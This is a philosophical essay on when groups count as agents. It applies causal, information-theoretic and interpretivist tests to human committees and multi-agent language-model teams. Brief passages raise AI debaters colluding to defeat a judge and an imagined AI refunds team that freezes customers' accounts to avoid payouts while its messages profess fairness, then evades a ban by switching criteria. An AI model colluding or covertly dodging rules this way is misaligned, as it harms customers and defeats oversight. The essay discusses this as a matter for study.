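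They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that responds rationally and follows different rules in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The courier passes because the roadworks change the rule. The lamp-post fails, and so does a simple thermostat, because it switches the boiler on below 19 degrees even if someone has wired the boiler to cool the room.

This excludes most of the absurd cases but not all, because the extra condition restricts how the thing behaves, not which utility function we ascribe to it. A faulty traffic light that changed its timing haphazardly whenever someone dug up a nearby street would still be a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function, since every response to the digging would be equally good. We also have to require a utility function that rules some responses out, and even then more than one such function may fit the behavior.

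### Changing the members and changing the group

So far the definition covers single agents. To apply it to a group, we need one model of the members and a simpler model in which the group is a single agent. We also need a translation between them, which specifies what each group-level variable stands for, how to restate an outcome for the members as an outcome for the group, and how to restate an intervention on the members as an intervention on the group. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if

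(what the members do after a change), translated = what the group does after (the change, translated)

The two sides have to agree on the probability of every outcome, for every change that the translation covers, including no change at all.

Suppose two AI agents run an online shop. One sets prices and the other orders stock, and we want to treat the pair as a single agent that wants profit. The company tells the stock agent that storage costs have doubled, so holding stock now reduces the pair's profit twice as fast. The pair passes the test if it ends up with the prices and stock levels that a single profit-seeker would choose at the new storage cost. It can fail even after a year of looking like one agent, for example if the stock agent orders less while the pricing agent, which hasn't heard the news, runs a sale that empties the shelves.

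Members who want the same thing do not automatically pass. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to file formats. Two agents each save half of a report in either the old format or the new one. If the formats differ, the report is useless and both agents score 0. If both use the old format, they each score 1, and if both use the new one, they each score 2. Each agent does the best it can given what the other is doing.

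The agents may then keep the old format forever, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both halves would choose the new format. The group-level model therefore predicts only one of the two outcomes the members could settle on, so it isn't a valid abstraction. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick the new format, and we can treat the pair as one agent.

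This result is mathematical, so it holds for AI agents that choose in the ways described and doesn't depend on an analogy with people. Giving two instances the same instruction is not enough to make them a collective agent, because it also matters how each reasons about the other.

### The actor and the critic

Members can also form a collective agent when none of them wants what the group wants. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with actor-critic programs, a common type of AI system that learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its score depends on its accuracy. The actor chooses an action, and its score is the critic's prediction for that action. Neither component's score is the reward itself, yet the program as a whole seems to pursue reward.

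Suppose such a program has to advertise a new game either by email or by post. An email campaign makes the game popular with probability 0.3 and a postal campaign with probability 0.6. The program gets its reward with probability 0.9 if the game is popular and 0.2 if it isn't. An accurate critic will predict:

- email: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- post: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The actor therefore chooses post. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same calculation and choice. If someone changes the probabilities, the critic's predictions change and the actor follows them, so the pair's choice still matches the single agent's. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so the single reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the pair.

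The proof explains how a program can have an incentive that its components seem to lack. Researchers can read an agent's incentives off a diagram of its situation. Applied to each of the two components, this method suggests that neither has an incentive to influence whether the game becomes popular, because the actor's objective depends only on the prediction and the critic's only on being right. But the whole program does have an incentive to make the game popular, which an engineer who checked the components one at a time would miss.

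The example covers a single decision and assumes the critic has already learned to predict perfectly. The group-level model also has no variable for the critic, so it could not predict that the actor would choose email if someone rigged the critic to overrate it. To predict that, we would have to go back to the components. Similarly, we can't use Ford's desire for profit to predict what Ford will do after a rival bribes its sales forecasters.

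### When fixed rules rule out an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. Suppose that every member whose behaviour makes up the group's decision follows a fixed rule, meaning one that stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Suppose also that the group-level model keeps all the detail about what the decision responds to, and that every change we can describe at the group level corresponds to some change lower down. Then the group's rule is also fixed, so the group isn't a non-trivial agent, because such an agent needs a rule that can change.

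The requirement about detail is easy to overlook. Suppose an office has two clerks, one who accepts every French letter and one who rejects every German letter. If our model of the office mentions only "letters", and the mail changes from mostly French to mostly German, the office will seem to have switched from a policy of accepting most letters to one of rejecting most of them, even though both clerks are following the same rules as before.

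The theorem is stricter about insects than Pettit is. If each bee follows a fixed rule, a hive isn't a non-trivial agent over a single summer, however well it finds flowers. Over thousands of years it might be one, since natural selection can change the bees' rules when the consequences of following them change.

The theorem's implications for language models are less clear. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, stress that the models in such groups usually adapt to what they read in their contexts, rather than by changing their internal settings while they work. If we treat everything in the context as input, each instance follows a fixed rule, and a team of them can't be a non-trivial agent as long as the group-level model leaves nothing out. If we treat what an instance has picked up about its task as part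 of its rule, the rule changes and the team might qualify. The definitions don't settle which treatment is right. The second seems closer to how we treat people, since we say that a courier who reads about roadworks has changed plans, even though the courier's brain may work just as it did before.

### Five countries vote on pollution

Real groups will rarely match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the test. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest country to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

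u = aq − bq² − dW²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and W is the pollution of all five together. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes that benefit tail off, and the third is the harm from pollution worldwide. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen.

To treat each country as an agent, they gave it a utility function of the same shape, U = Aq − Bq² − DW². If all five countries do the best they can given what the others do, each one pollutes by

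q = A/2B − (D/B)W

They then lowered each citizen's a, as a tax or a campaign might. If the countries really behave like agents, it should be possible to translate these changes into changes in the countries' preferences so that the formula gives the pollution the votes produce. A neural network learned a translation from 1,000 examples, and the researchers tested it on 500 new ones.

They tried three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) system, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Under median voting, it picks the median vote. Under the random dictator system, it picks the level preferred by a randomly chosen citizen. The table compares the country model's average error, summed over the five countries, with the error from predicting that the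 intervention would make no difference.

| Voting system | Error of predicting no change | Error of the country model | How the country model compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | About 9% worse |
| Median vote | 1.248 | 0.142 | About 89% better |
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | About 95% better |

The VCG result was guaranteed, because adding up citizens' utility functions of this shape gives another function of the same shape. The country is therefore exactly the kind of agent the model describes, and the small remaining error comes from fitting the model. The median voting result is more interesting because it was not guaranteed. With a random dictator, the country always pursues one citizen's goals, but that citizen may differ each time, so no single set of preferences for the country predicts the result.

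These results are weaker evidence for group-level prediction than they look, because predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat. A fairer baseline would be a second neural network trained on the same 1,000 examples to predict pollution directly, without ascribing preferences to anyone. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so we can't tell whether the country model would predict any better than that network. The translation also requires data on what happened to each of the 1,000 citizens, so the forecaster needs no less information about the members. She does save the work of calculating how they will all vote. That could be valuable for a group too complicated to simulate, which is the use Jørgensen and colleagues have in mind, but their own simulation runs on a laptop in a few minutes.

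The test also does not exclude dictatorships, whereas List and Pettit's theory does. If one known dictator ruled a country permanently, the country model would predict the country's behavior perfectly by assigning it the dictator's preferences. The test identifies groups that behave like one agent, including those that do so because one member is in charge.

### Applying the test to language models

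Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents in an appendix but report no experiments on them. They suggest an application to debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue before a judge and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. If the debaters colluded, acting as one agent with a goal other than truthful debate, the judge could no longer rely on either. A proof that the debaters could not form a collective agent would be reassuring. The theorem about fixed rules is a first step toward such a proof, though its conditions are demanding.

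To run the test on a real AI team, an engineer would need to decide which changes to make and how to translate them. She could tell one agent that storage costs have doubled and see whether the whole shop adjusts. This should be easier than testing a company, since nobody can rerun Ford's last financial year with a different finance director. Ferrarotti and colleagues note that researchers can alter the prompts of language-model agents and replay their interactions. But the framework describes where agents end up once each has adjusted to the others, and some learning agents cycle without ever settling.

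### More information in less detail

Another family of tests, which doesn't use utility, began in 2013, when Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory of causal emergence. They measured how much we learn about a system's next state if we set its present state at random, first in full detail and then in a simplified description. If the simplified description scores higher, the system shows causal emergence. Hoel told Quanta Magazine (*A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, 2017) that this was "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real".

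The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, objects that the higher score is an artefact. In his eight-state example, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads back to itself. If all eight are equally likely at the start, knowing the starting state gives us about 0.54 bits of information about the next one. We can then group states 1 to 7 as A and call state 8 B. If A and B are equally likely at the start, knowing which one the system starts in gives us a full bit.

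The simplified description seems to contain more information only because B now has a one in two chance of coming up, whereas state 8 had a one in eight chance. With the same odds, both descriptions give 0.54 bits. Aaronson adds that we should expect this, since anyone who knows the exact state can work out whether it belongs to A or B.

Defenders reply that the theory is about causation, not prediction. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the effect also appears with many other measures, and that the quantity Aaronson prefers isn't traditionally a measure of causation. But in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) describes the original theory as incomplete, partly because it relied on a single measure. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later versions also require the simplified states to predict the detailed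 ones to a set accuracy.

An interpretivist doesn't need to take sides, because Dennett's case for simple descriptions rests on their predicting well with little effort, not on their containing more information than detailed ones. The eight-state system also has no desires at either level of description, whichever side is right.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

More recent tests compare the whole with its parts. Imagine a staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, so that flipping either one turns the light on or off. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, looking at one of them tells us nothing about whether the light is on, but looking at both tells us for certain. Information that we can get only from the parts together is *synergy*. If two thermometers hang in the same room, by contrast, either tells us what the other does, and their information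 is *redundant*. For two sources, the total divides into four parts:

total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses this division in experiments on whether groups of AI agents are more than aggregates. Ten instances of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

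The game is hard because agents that think alike can get stuck. Suppose the target is 237 and all ten agents guess the midpoint of the range still open to them. They first guess 25, which makes 250 and is too high. Over the next four rounds they guess 12, 18, 21 and 23, and each total is too low. Then they guess 24, which makes 240 and is too high. There is no whole number between 23 and 24, so they are stuck, although they would win if seven of them guessed 24 and three guessed 23.

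Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement it.

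Riedl measured pairwise synergy, which is the information that two agents' current guesses together provide about their next guesses and that neither provides alone. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses predict whether the whole group's next total will be too high or too low. A high score on the second measure suggests that the agents' behaviour is tightly linked to the group's result.

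| Condition | Groups with significant pairwise synergy | How well three agents predict the group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No better than chance |
| Persona | 44% | No better than chance |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Clearly better than chance |

Riedl concludes that groups of agents told to think about the other agents formed integrated, goal-directed units, while the remaining groups were closer to loose collections. Yet the groups given this instruction were the least likely to show significant pairwise synergy. They differed from the rest in being stable and predictable. Riedl attributes that stability mainly to alignment between pairs of agents, since three agents together predicted the group's behaviour hardly any better than the best two of them.

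The evidence for synergy also depends on how one analyses the data. Riedl's other main test compares how well the group's present error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses predict it. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score individually, and chance alone would give up to 5%, but the pooled results were highly significant. In one stricter analysis of pairwise synergy, Riedl sorted the guesses into three sizes instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that mechanically guessed midpoints. Only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy. When Riedl kept the three sizes but corrected for trends over time instead of comparing the groups with simulated agents, every condition except that one showed significant synergy.

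Thinking about others didn't make the groups significantly more likely to win, either. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both, and each increased the benefit of the other by about 27%. This makes sense in the guessing game, where the agents have to differ enough to avoid all guessing 24 but still work towards the same total.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups using three of them won between 51% and 75% of their games, depending on the model and the condition, and showed some evidence of synergy. Groups using the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, never won more than 14% and mostly swung between too high and too low. Some agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, kept trying to work out how 8 could be too low and 9 too high. The reason was that other agents had changed their guesses.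 Riedl had to add an instruction telling the Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

### What later work adds

A year later, Riedl and Rosas (2026) proposed a general standard in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They hold that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. By this standard, showing that a team beats a single agent isn't enough, because the team might win simply by having more attempts.

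Riedl and Rosas also argue that parts which behave identically can produce only redundancy. A team made up of instances of one model therefore needs to give them different roles, or at least different contexts, before it can show any synergy. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what to count as a part, which outcome to measure, or over what period. Dividing up the information completely also becomes unmanageable with six or more sources, so researchers studying larger teams have to work with pairs and trios or summary scores.

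As with other correlations, a high value on these measures may also reflect a common cause rather than interaction. If two crawlers receive the same news alert and request the same page, their behaviour will be closely related even if neither affects the other. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which looks for coalitions by measuring the information that AI systems' internal states share, acknowledges that its method can't by itself distinguish interaction from common input. In its language-model tests, the "members" were positions in a text that one model was processing, not separate agents.

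### Synergy without a goal

The staircase light has as much synergy as two switches can have, but it has no goals. More complicated systems can also have synergy without goals. Riedl's tests come from *Reconciling emergences*, which illustrates them with the Game of Life, a simulated flock of birds and recordings of brain activity. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition into the results, because synergy describes how parts relate to a whole and can arise in something as simple as the spread of a contagion.

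More generally, no amount of synergy could establish a goal, because measures of information depend on how well one thing predicts another, not on which outcomes are better. Suppose we swap the words "hit" and "miss" throughout the records of a group that nearly always hits its target. Every measure of information stays the same, because the agents' guesses predict the new labels as well as the old ones, but we would now have to ascribe the opposite goal. A utility function does rank outcomes, so the causal test can distinguish a group that seeks something from one that avoids it, at least once we exclude constant functions.

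A group can also have a goal with very little synergy. The hundred agents that answered emails could replace one another. This redundancy helped make the team's goal a good guide to its behaviour. Riedl and Rosas describe synergy as fragile, because it can disappear when a single part fails. If Pettit is right that an agent keeps pursuing its ends even when some of its workings change, we should expect many group agents to rely heavily on redundancy.

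Synergy is still evidence that the members' behaviour fits together in a way we would miss by studying each one alone. To find out whether a group also has a goal, we have to change something and see how the group responds. In the guessing game, an experimenter could secretly move the target from 237 to 300, or force one agent to guess 50 every time and see whether the others make up for it. Even if they did, we might not need to interpret the group, because each agent is already instructed to help reach the number. It would be more surprising if the agents had no instructions about a total, yet their guesses kept adding up to 237 and returned to it after the experimenter replaced three agents.

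## Outward behaviour and inner workings

An experimenter has to read the prompts of the agents in a guessing game to check that they have no instructions about a total. That means looking inside the group, and it isn't obvious that interpretivism allows this. If being an agent consists in being predictable from the intentional stance, only behaviour should count. List and Pettit say a system's make-up can be indirect evidence of how it will perform, but that we should ascribe attitudes to it based on its performance. Tollefsen similarly treats beliefs as dispositions of a whole system rather than as states inside it.

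### The marionette and the look-up table

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain. A computer on Mars works out what the body should do and controls its nerves by radio. The body behaves just as a person would, so we could predict it equally well from the intentional stance. But it seems to be a puppet with no beliefs.

Pettit replies that whatever organises an agent's behaviour has to be within the agent. The body controlled by a computer on Mars fails this condition because the organising happens outside it. The body and the computer together meet the condition, and an interpretivist can say that they make up one agent with parts on two planets. The condition requires looking inside a system, but only to find out where the control comes from, not how it works. It also gives sensible results for groups. A shell company whose directors sign whatever the owner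 sends them may behave like a shrewd investor, but the owner makes the shrewd decisions.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that is harder to exclude. Its programmers write out every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's remarks are all sensible. They might give that party the personality of an elderly aunt. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The list would be finite but enormous. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the conversation could go in 10⁶⁰ ways, which is billions for every atom in the Earth.

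This machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He accepts that a machine that could learn and solve problems would be intelligent in its own right, rather than merely repeating its programmers' cleverness. He concludes only that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

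One response is to look more closely at the behaviour. According to *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the machine's use of language, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This would let an interpretivist exclude the machine without examining its inner workings. But it is hard to say what in its use of language shows this, because Block has stipulated that every answer is sensible. The machine runs out of things to say after an hour, but the programmers could have prepared for two hours, or for any other fixed length.

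Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, replies that using a look-up table is no sign of mindlessness. A ship's navigator looks up the answers to hard trigonometry problems in a book. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty answers to questions nobody had yet asked, the answers would still have been his. So if we found a table behind a brilliant conversation, we should conclude that an intelligent agent had produced it, though we might not know who or when. Dennett grants that such a table could in principle exist without anyone having thought up the answers. But he doesn't think a theory of belief has to cover that possibility, any more than biology has to cover a cow that gives birth to a shark.

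Dennett thinks a believer needs some inner structure. Someone with a head full of sawdust couldn't have beliefs, because nothing in it could change as the beliefs changed. But he starts from what people do and asks what inside them accounts for it. If two people recognised faces by quite different methods but did equally well in every test, he would not ascribe different beliefs to them just because their methods differed.

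Some groups are a little like Block's machine. Suppose the staff of a call centre read out answers from a binder that a consultant wrote ten years ago. The answers may show a fine understanding of the customers, but that understanding is the consultant's. If the staff themselves revise the binder whenever its advice turns out to be bad, they are more like Wilde. We could find out which kind of group they are by reading the centre's records, or by waiting until the company changes its products and seeing whether the answers change too.

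### Where a group stops

For a person, the skull separates inner workings from outward behaviour well enough. Neurons fire inside it, while walking and talking happen outside. A group has no such boundary, and its members do both its thinking and its acting. If everything the members do counted as inner workings, a library team would have no behaviour, because it can't shelve a book unless a member does. If it all counted as behaviour, an interpreter could use every memo and conversation in the building as evidence, and her method would hardly differ from that of a functionalist, who ascribes attitudes on the basis of internal states with the right causes and effects.

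A functionalist critic of Tollefsen, List and Pettit proposes, on the interpretivists' behalf, a way to separate a group's behaviour from its inner workings. On this proposal, a member's act is the group's behaviour if and only if it engages with something external to the group. Putting a book back on the shelf is behaviour of the library team, because the book isn't part of the team. A discussion among the members about where the book belongs is internal.

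"Engages" is vague, as the critic admits. People who talk also warm the room and move the air, and if that counted as engaging, every discussion would be outward behaviour. More seriously, members of a parliament address the public gallery as well as one another. And if a committee brings in a secretary from another department to take minutes, it would be odd if that made the whole discussion outward behaviour.

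### Two committees and a coin

The critic then describes a case in which outward behaviour can't settle what two groups intend. A philosophy department chooses its committees by drawing names from an urn, and by chance the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five members. Whenever these five engage with the outside world, their behaviour belongs to both committees.

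Usually we can still tell which committee intended what. An email about teaching methods will probably carry the teaching committee's signature. If the members hide alarm clocks around the department to disrupt lectures, we can't tell from the clocks which committee planned the prank, but the members would tell us if we asked. Interpretivists can take into account this disposition to answer as well as actual behaviour.

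So the critic changes the example to remove the chance to ask. Each committee can now dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that a coin flip will decide what the committees intend, then flips the coin.

| Coin | The teaching committee intends to end | The public engagement committee intends to end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Itself | Itself | Both committees are gone |
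| Tails | The public engagement committee | The teaching committee | Both committees are gone |

The committees cease to exist at once, so neither can explain afterwards what it intended. Asking just before the flip wouldn't help, because nobody yet knows how the coin will land. If it lands heads, the five members know that each committee intended to end itself, but an interpreter limited to outward behaviour can't find this out. The critic concludes that interpretivism misses a plain fact about the committees' intentions, whereas a functionalist can look at what happened in the meeting.

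### Can the interpretivist escape?

The critic rejects four replies, one of which is that there was only ever one group. That reply fails because the committees had different duties, and a single group can't both have a duty and lack it. Interpretivists also need to distinguish between groups with the same members to explain how Gilbert's dress code committee can have a view on spandex when a phone committee made up of the same people has none.

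An interpretivist might say instead that there is no fact about which committee intended what. The critic answers that the members were there and have no doubt about it. But the members only saw a coin land heads after someone had announced what heads would mean. Everyone can accept that this happened and still disagree about whether it gave the committees different intentions. Perhaps it gave them intentions only on paper, like the "reason for leaving" on a form that someone fills in at random. Still, this reply conflicts with our normal practice of trusting members who remember what their committee decided.

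It is less plausible to deny that the committees intended anything at all. As the critic points out, they are ordinary committees that behaved rationally and could speak until the end. It would be strange to say they had no intentions just because they carried them out so quickly.

The last reply is to count the meeting as outward behaviour, so that the interpreter can listen to the announcement, look at the coin and get the right answer. The critic objects that interpretivism would then differ too little from functionalism to be interesting. Even if that is right, it isn't a reason to think interpretivism false.

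A better reply, which the critic dismisses too quickly, is that heads and tails leave the committees with different dispositions to behave outwardly. Suppose the university had abolished the committees' special power the day before without telling anyone. Both committees would have survived the flip. If we had then asked the teaching committee what it had tried to do, it would have said after heads that it had tried to end itself, and after tails that it had tried to end the other committee. The critic allows only dispositions that an interpreter could actually observe, and no interpreter could observe these once the committees are gone. But a vase is fragile even if a guard would always catch it. Pettit's robustness condition and Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test also depend on what a group would do in situations that never arise, so interpretivists need dispositions of this kind anyway.

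We can know what the committees would have said only by knowing how the coin landed, which is a fact about what happened inside the meeting. An interpretivist can accept this by distinguishing the evidence for an intention from what makes it true that the group has it. A brain scan might show that a paralysed patient would squeeze the doctor's hand if she could. The doctor could treat the scan as good evidence of what she wants without holding that wanting is a pattern on a scan.

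### Opening the black box

Fabian Corver is an interpretivist who gives a group's inner workings a great deal of weight as evidence. *Explaining collective agency* (2025) argues that the primary evidence for what a group believes and intends should be the beliefs and intentions of the members who take part in its internal processes, and that we can't interpret the group accurately without examining those processes. Many defenders of group agency disagree. They think we can interpret a company without knowing what happens inside it, just as we can interpret a person without knowing about her neurons.

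This is plausible when a group's behaviour is ambiguous. If a company buys the field next to its factory, it may want to expand, to stop a rival from building there, or to please a director who keeps horses. We might have to observe the company's outward behaviour for years to find out which, but the directors could probably tell us today.

An interpreter who follows Corver's advice doesn't have to count how many members of a group privately share an attitude. If every member of a legislature votes for a ban they privately oppose, the useful evidence is what they intend to do as legislators, such as defend the ban if someone challenges it.

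Treating the members' attitudes as the *primary* evidence is harder to defend. Suppose the directors all sincerely say that the field is for a new workshop, but the company then passes up four good chances to build one and buys the next field along as soon as the rival bids for it. The company's behaviour seems a better guide to what it wants than its directors' attitudes are.

Looking inside a company also needn't mean looking into anyone's head. The law professor Elise Bant (2024), in *'Systems Intentionality'*, sets out a model of corporate responsibility on which companies show their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they actually follow. Suppose a bank's software keeps charging people who have closed their accounts, and its complaints department has a standard letter refusing refunds. If no employee ever decided that the bank should do this, we would find no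 such plan by interpreting the employees, but the software and the letter would still be fairly good evidence that the bank means to keep the money. Some of this evidence is on each side of the critic's line between outward behaviour and inner workings, since the letters go to customers while the instruction to send them stays inside the bank.

### Five instances in two teams

AI teams can come close to being like committees that can dissolve each other by thought, which no university has. An online shop could use the same five instances as both its refunds team and its fraud team, switching between the two jobs many times an hour. If they freeze a customer's account, the fraud team might have done it because she looked like an impostor, or the refunds team might have done it to delay paying her. The shop's records show only which instance froze the account, which doesn't identify the team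 because every instance belongs to both. The shop also shuts down all five instances at midnight, so nobody can question them the next morning.

Unlike the department, the shop can rerun its teams. If an engineer has saved the instances' contexts, she can restart all five from just after the freeze and change something. She might tell them that the customer has proved her identity, which should end the freeze if the fraud team wanted it. In another run, she might tell them that the customer has withdrawn her claim, which should end the freeze if the refunds team wanted it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a run from an earlier point might go differently. This is not much of an obstacle, because the saved text includes the choices the instances made.

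The shop is imaginary, but the method doesn't rest on an analogy with human groups, because Ferrarotti and colleagues note that researchers can already replay agents' interactions with altered prompts. Dispositions that the critic would call unrealisable in a committee can therefore be quite easy to observe in an AI team after the team has ended.

### Reading the messages

Reading what the instances wrote to one another would be quicker. Nobody can do this with a brain, because neurons don't send each other sentences. By the critic's criterion, the messages are internal as long as whatever carries them is part of the team. This criterion is awkward to apply to software. If the instances leave notes in a folder that belongs to the shop's accounts department, writing a note counts as outward behaviour because it engages with something external. If they used a private folder instead, the notes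 would be internal, even though the instances would be writing the same things for the same reasons.

Reading the log can be interpretation or inspection of a mechanism, depending on how the reader uses it. Suppose one instance writes that the customer has three accounts under different names and that the team should freeze this one first. An interpreter who takes this as a claim and a proposal is ascribing a belief and a goal to the instance, as she would to a colleague she overheard. An engineer who knows that any message containing the word "freeze" makes a program lock the account can predict the lock without considering what the message means. She is inspecting the mechanism, and so is someone who only counts the messages between each pair of instances.

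The interpreter who reads the message has so far interpreted only one member of the team. To reach a conclusion about the team, she has to see whether the others relied on the message, argued with it or ignored it. If one instance suggests rejecting every refund and the others don't adopt the idea, it isn't the team's plan. She also can't assume that the instances act on the reasons they give, any more than she could with people. Still, a log can reveal a plan before the team carries it out, which outward behaviour rarely does.

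An interpretivist can accept all this evidence and keep her view, provided that she lets what the team does and would do settle any conflict. Suppose the log is full of agreements to treat every claim fairly, but the team freezes the account of nearly everyone who claims more than £200. When the shop forbids freezing accounts for suspicious names, the team starts freezing them for suspicious addresses. The interpretivist should say that the team is trying to avoid large refunds, however fair-minded the messages sound. Someone who treated the members' attitudes as the primary evidence would have more reason to hesitate, and a functionalist would want to find the states inside the team that lead to the freezes.

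She loses some of the case for interpreting groups in the first place. Part of the appeal of Tollefsen's Ford example was that we could predict the discount while knowing nothing about Ford's pricing meetings. If an interpreter of the refunds team needs the log, a rival who interprets the five instances one by one must have it too, and may well predict just as accurately. If a thousand instances wrote a hundred thousand messages a day, neither interpreter could read more than a sample. The team's interpreter might then do best to predict from the team's goal and read the messages only when the team does something she didn't expect.

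## Design stance and intentional stance for built systems

The engineer who built an AI refunds team can consult its messages, the instructions she gave each instance, the program that passes work between instances, and the rules for determining when a job is done. If she can look up what the team is supposed to do, it isn't obvious why she should ever ask what it wants.

### The chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers a computer that plays chess. Its program is a list of instructions, so anyone who has the program can in principle predict the computer's reply to any move by following them. This is a prediction from the design stance, and it will be right unless the machine breaks down. But the best chess computers of the time were already too complicated for their designers to predict in this way. An opponent did better to work out which move would be best, given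 the rules and the aim of winning, and to expect the computer to play it.

The opponent assumes that the computer works as designed and that the design is good, so her prediction can be wrong if either assumption is false. If someone spills water into the computer, we need the physical stance to predict what happens next. If the program handles its pawns badly, the opponent may expect a sound move when the computer is about to blunder. A programmer who knew about the flaw could have predicted the mistake. The computer's goals are also little help in predicting its move when several moves are equally good, or when the opponent plays too badly to find the best one.

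For Dennett, the choice of stance is practical. The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone improving the program takes the design stance, and someone repairing the machine takes the physical stance. The same person could take all three at different times. In this early paper he doesn't yet claim that the computer really has beliefs, since the opponent would make the same predictions whatever she called the states she ascribed to it.

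### What people write and what training produces

Programmers wrote every line of the chess program, even if they couldn't work through it to predict a move. In an AI collective, people write only the roles, prompts, permissions, any voting rule, and the routing that determines which agent works next. The models that fill the roles get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers to improve the outputs. Nobody specifies how the finished model will work, and engineers can rarely tell from the numbers what it will do with a particular request. The design stance therefore works much better for the written part of a collective than for the trained part.

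In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) built the same team of four travel-planning agents in three ways, using one model throughout. The team had to plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500. When the developer fixed the order of the steps, each agent ran once, and the job took four calls to the model. When the agents delegated work to one another, the job took seven calls and about nineteen times as much input text.

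A tool such as a web search can belong to either part of the system. The developer can make the search a fixed step, so that it will happen, or give the tool to an agent and let the model decide whether to use it. Orogat and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini never used a tool that its instructions described as optional, and so never produced a valid plan. When the instructions named the tool as the way to get prices, the model used it and completed the task. A newer model, Opus 5, used the tool with either wording. An engineer who read the optional wording without knowing which model would receive it couldn't have predicted whether the model would use the tool.

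Prompts belong to the written part of the system, but they don't work like code. To predict what an agent will do when told to keep the hotel within budget, we ask what someone who understood and followed the instruction would do. We then take the intentional stance toward the agent, even if we take the design stance toward the team. The two stances are compatible because the design stance only assumes that each part will do its job, whatever sort of part it is. But the goals we ascribe this way belong to the agent, and the team may have none of its own.

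### A vote, a research team and a swarm

Suppose five instances of a model vote on whether an invoice is fraudulent. We know from the design that there will be five votes, that three matching votes will decide the result, and that nothing else will happen. If each instance is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, a real danger with copies of one model, the figure stays at 80%. We can calculate these figures from the design, but we have to measure how far the errors overlap. Ascribing the goal of catching fraud to the ensemble wouldn't improve the prediction. If the invoice is illegible, the ensemble can't ask for a better copy and will still count the five votes.

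The design of an AI research team leaves more of the team's behaviour open. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a team in which a lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents that search in parallel. The lead agent then decides whether to do more research, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end. We can predict some of this team's behaviour without knowing what it is researching. For example, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory, so it should still have the plan after the system cuts off the older part of a very long context.

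The design also affects when a team calls its models, which matters to whoever supplies the computing power. In *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026) ran each of three arrangements of agents 500 times. The gaps between calls clustered around two lengths when agents sent work to several others at once, but not when agents worked one after another.

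However, Anthropic says that nobody can fix the path of the research in advance, because each discovery affects what the team should look for next. To predict its searches, we have to consider what it is trying to find. In one test, the team had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. It divided the job among its subagents and found the answers, but a single agent searching step by step did not. We could have predicted the division of labour from the goal of a complete list and the means available. We could also expect a subagent to try a company's official filings if the company's website were down. But these predictions are only weak evidence that the team has goals of its own, because we could make most of them by interpreting the lead agent and its subagents individually.

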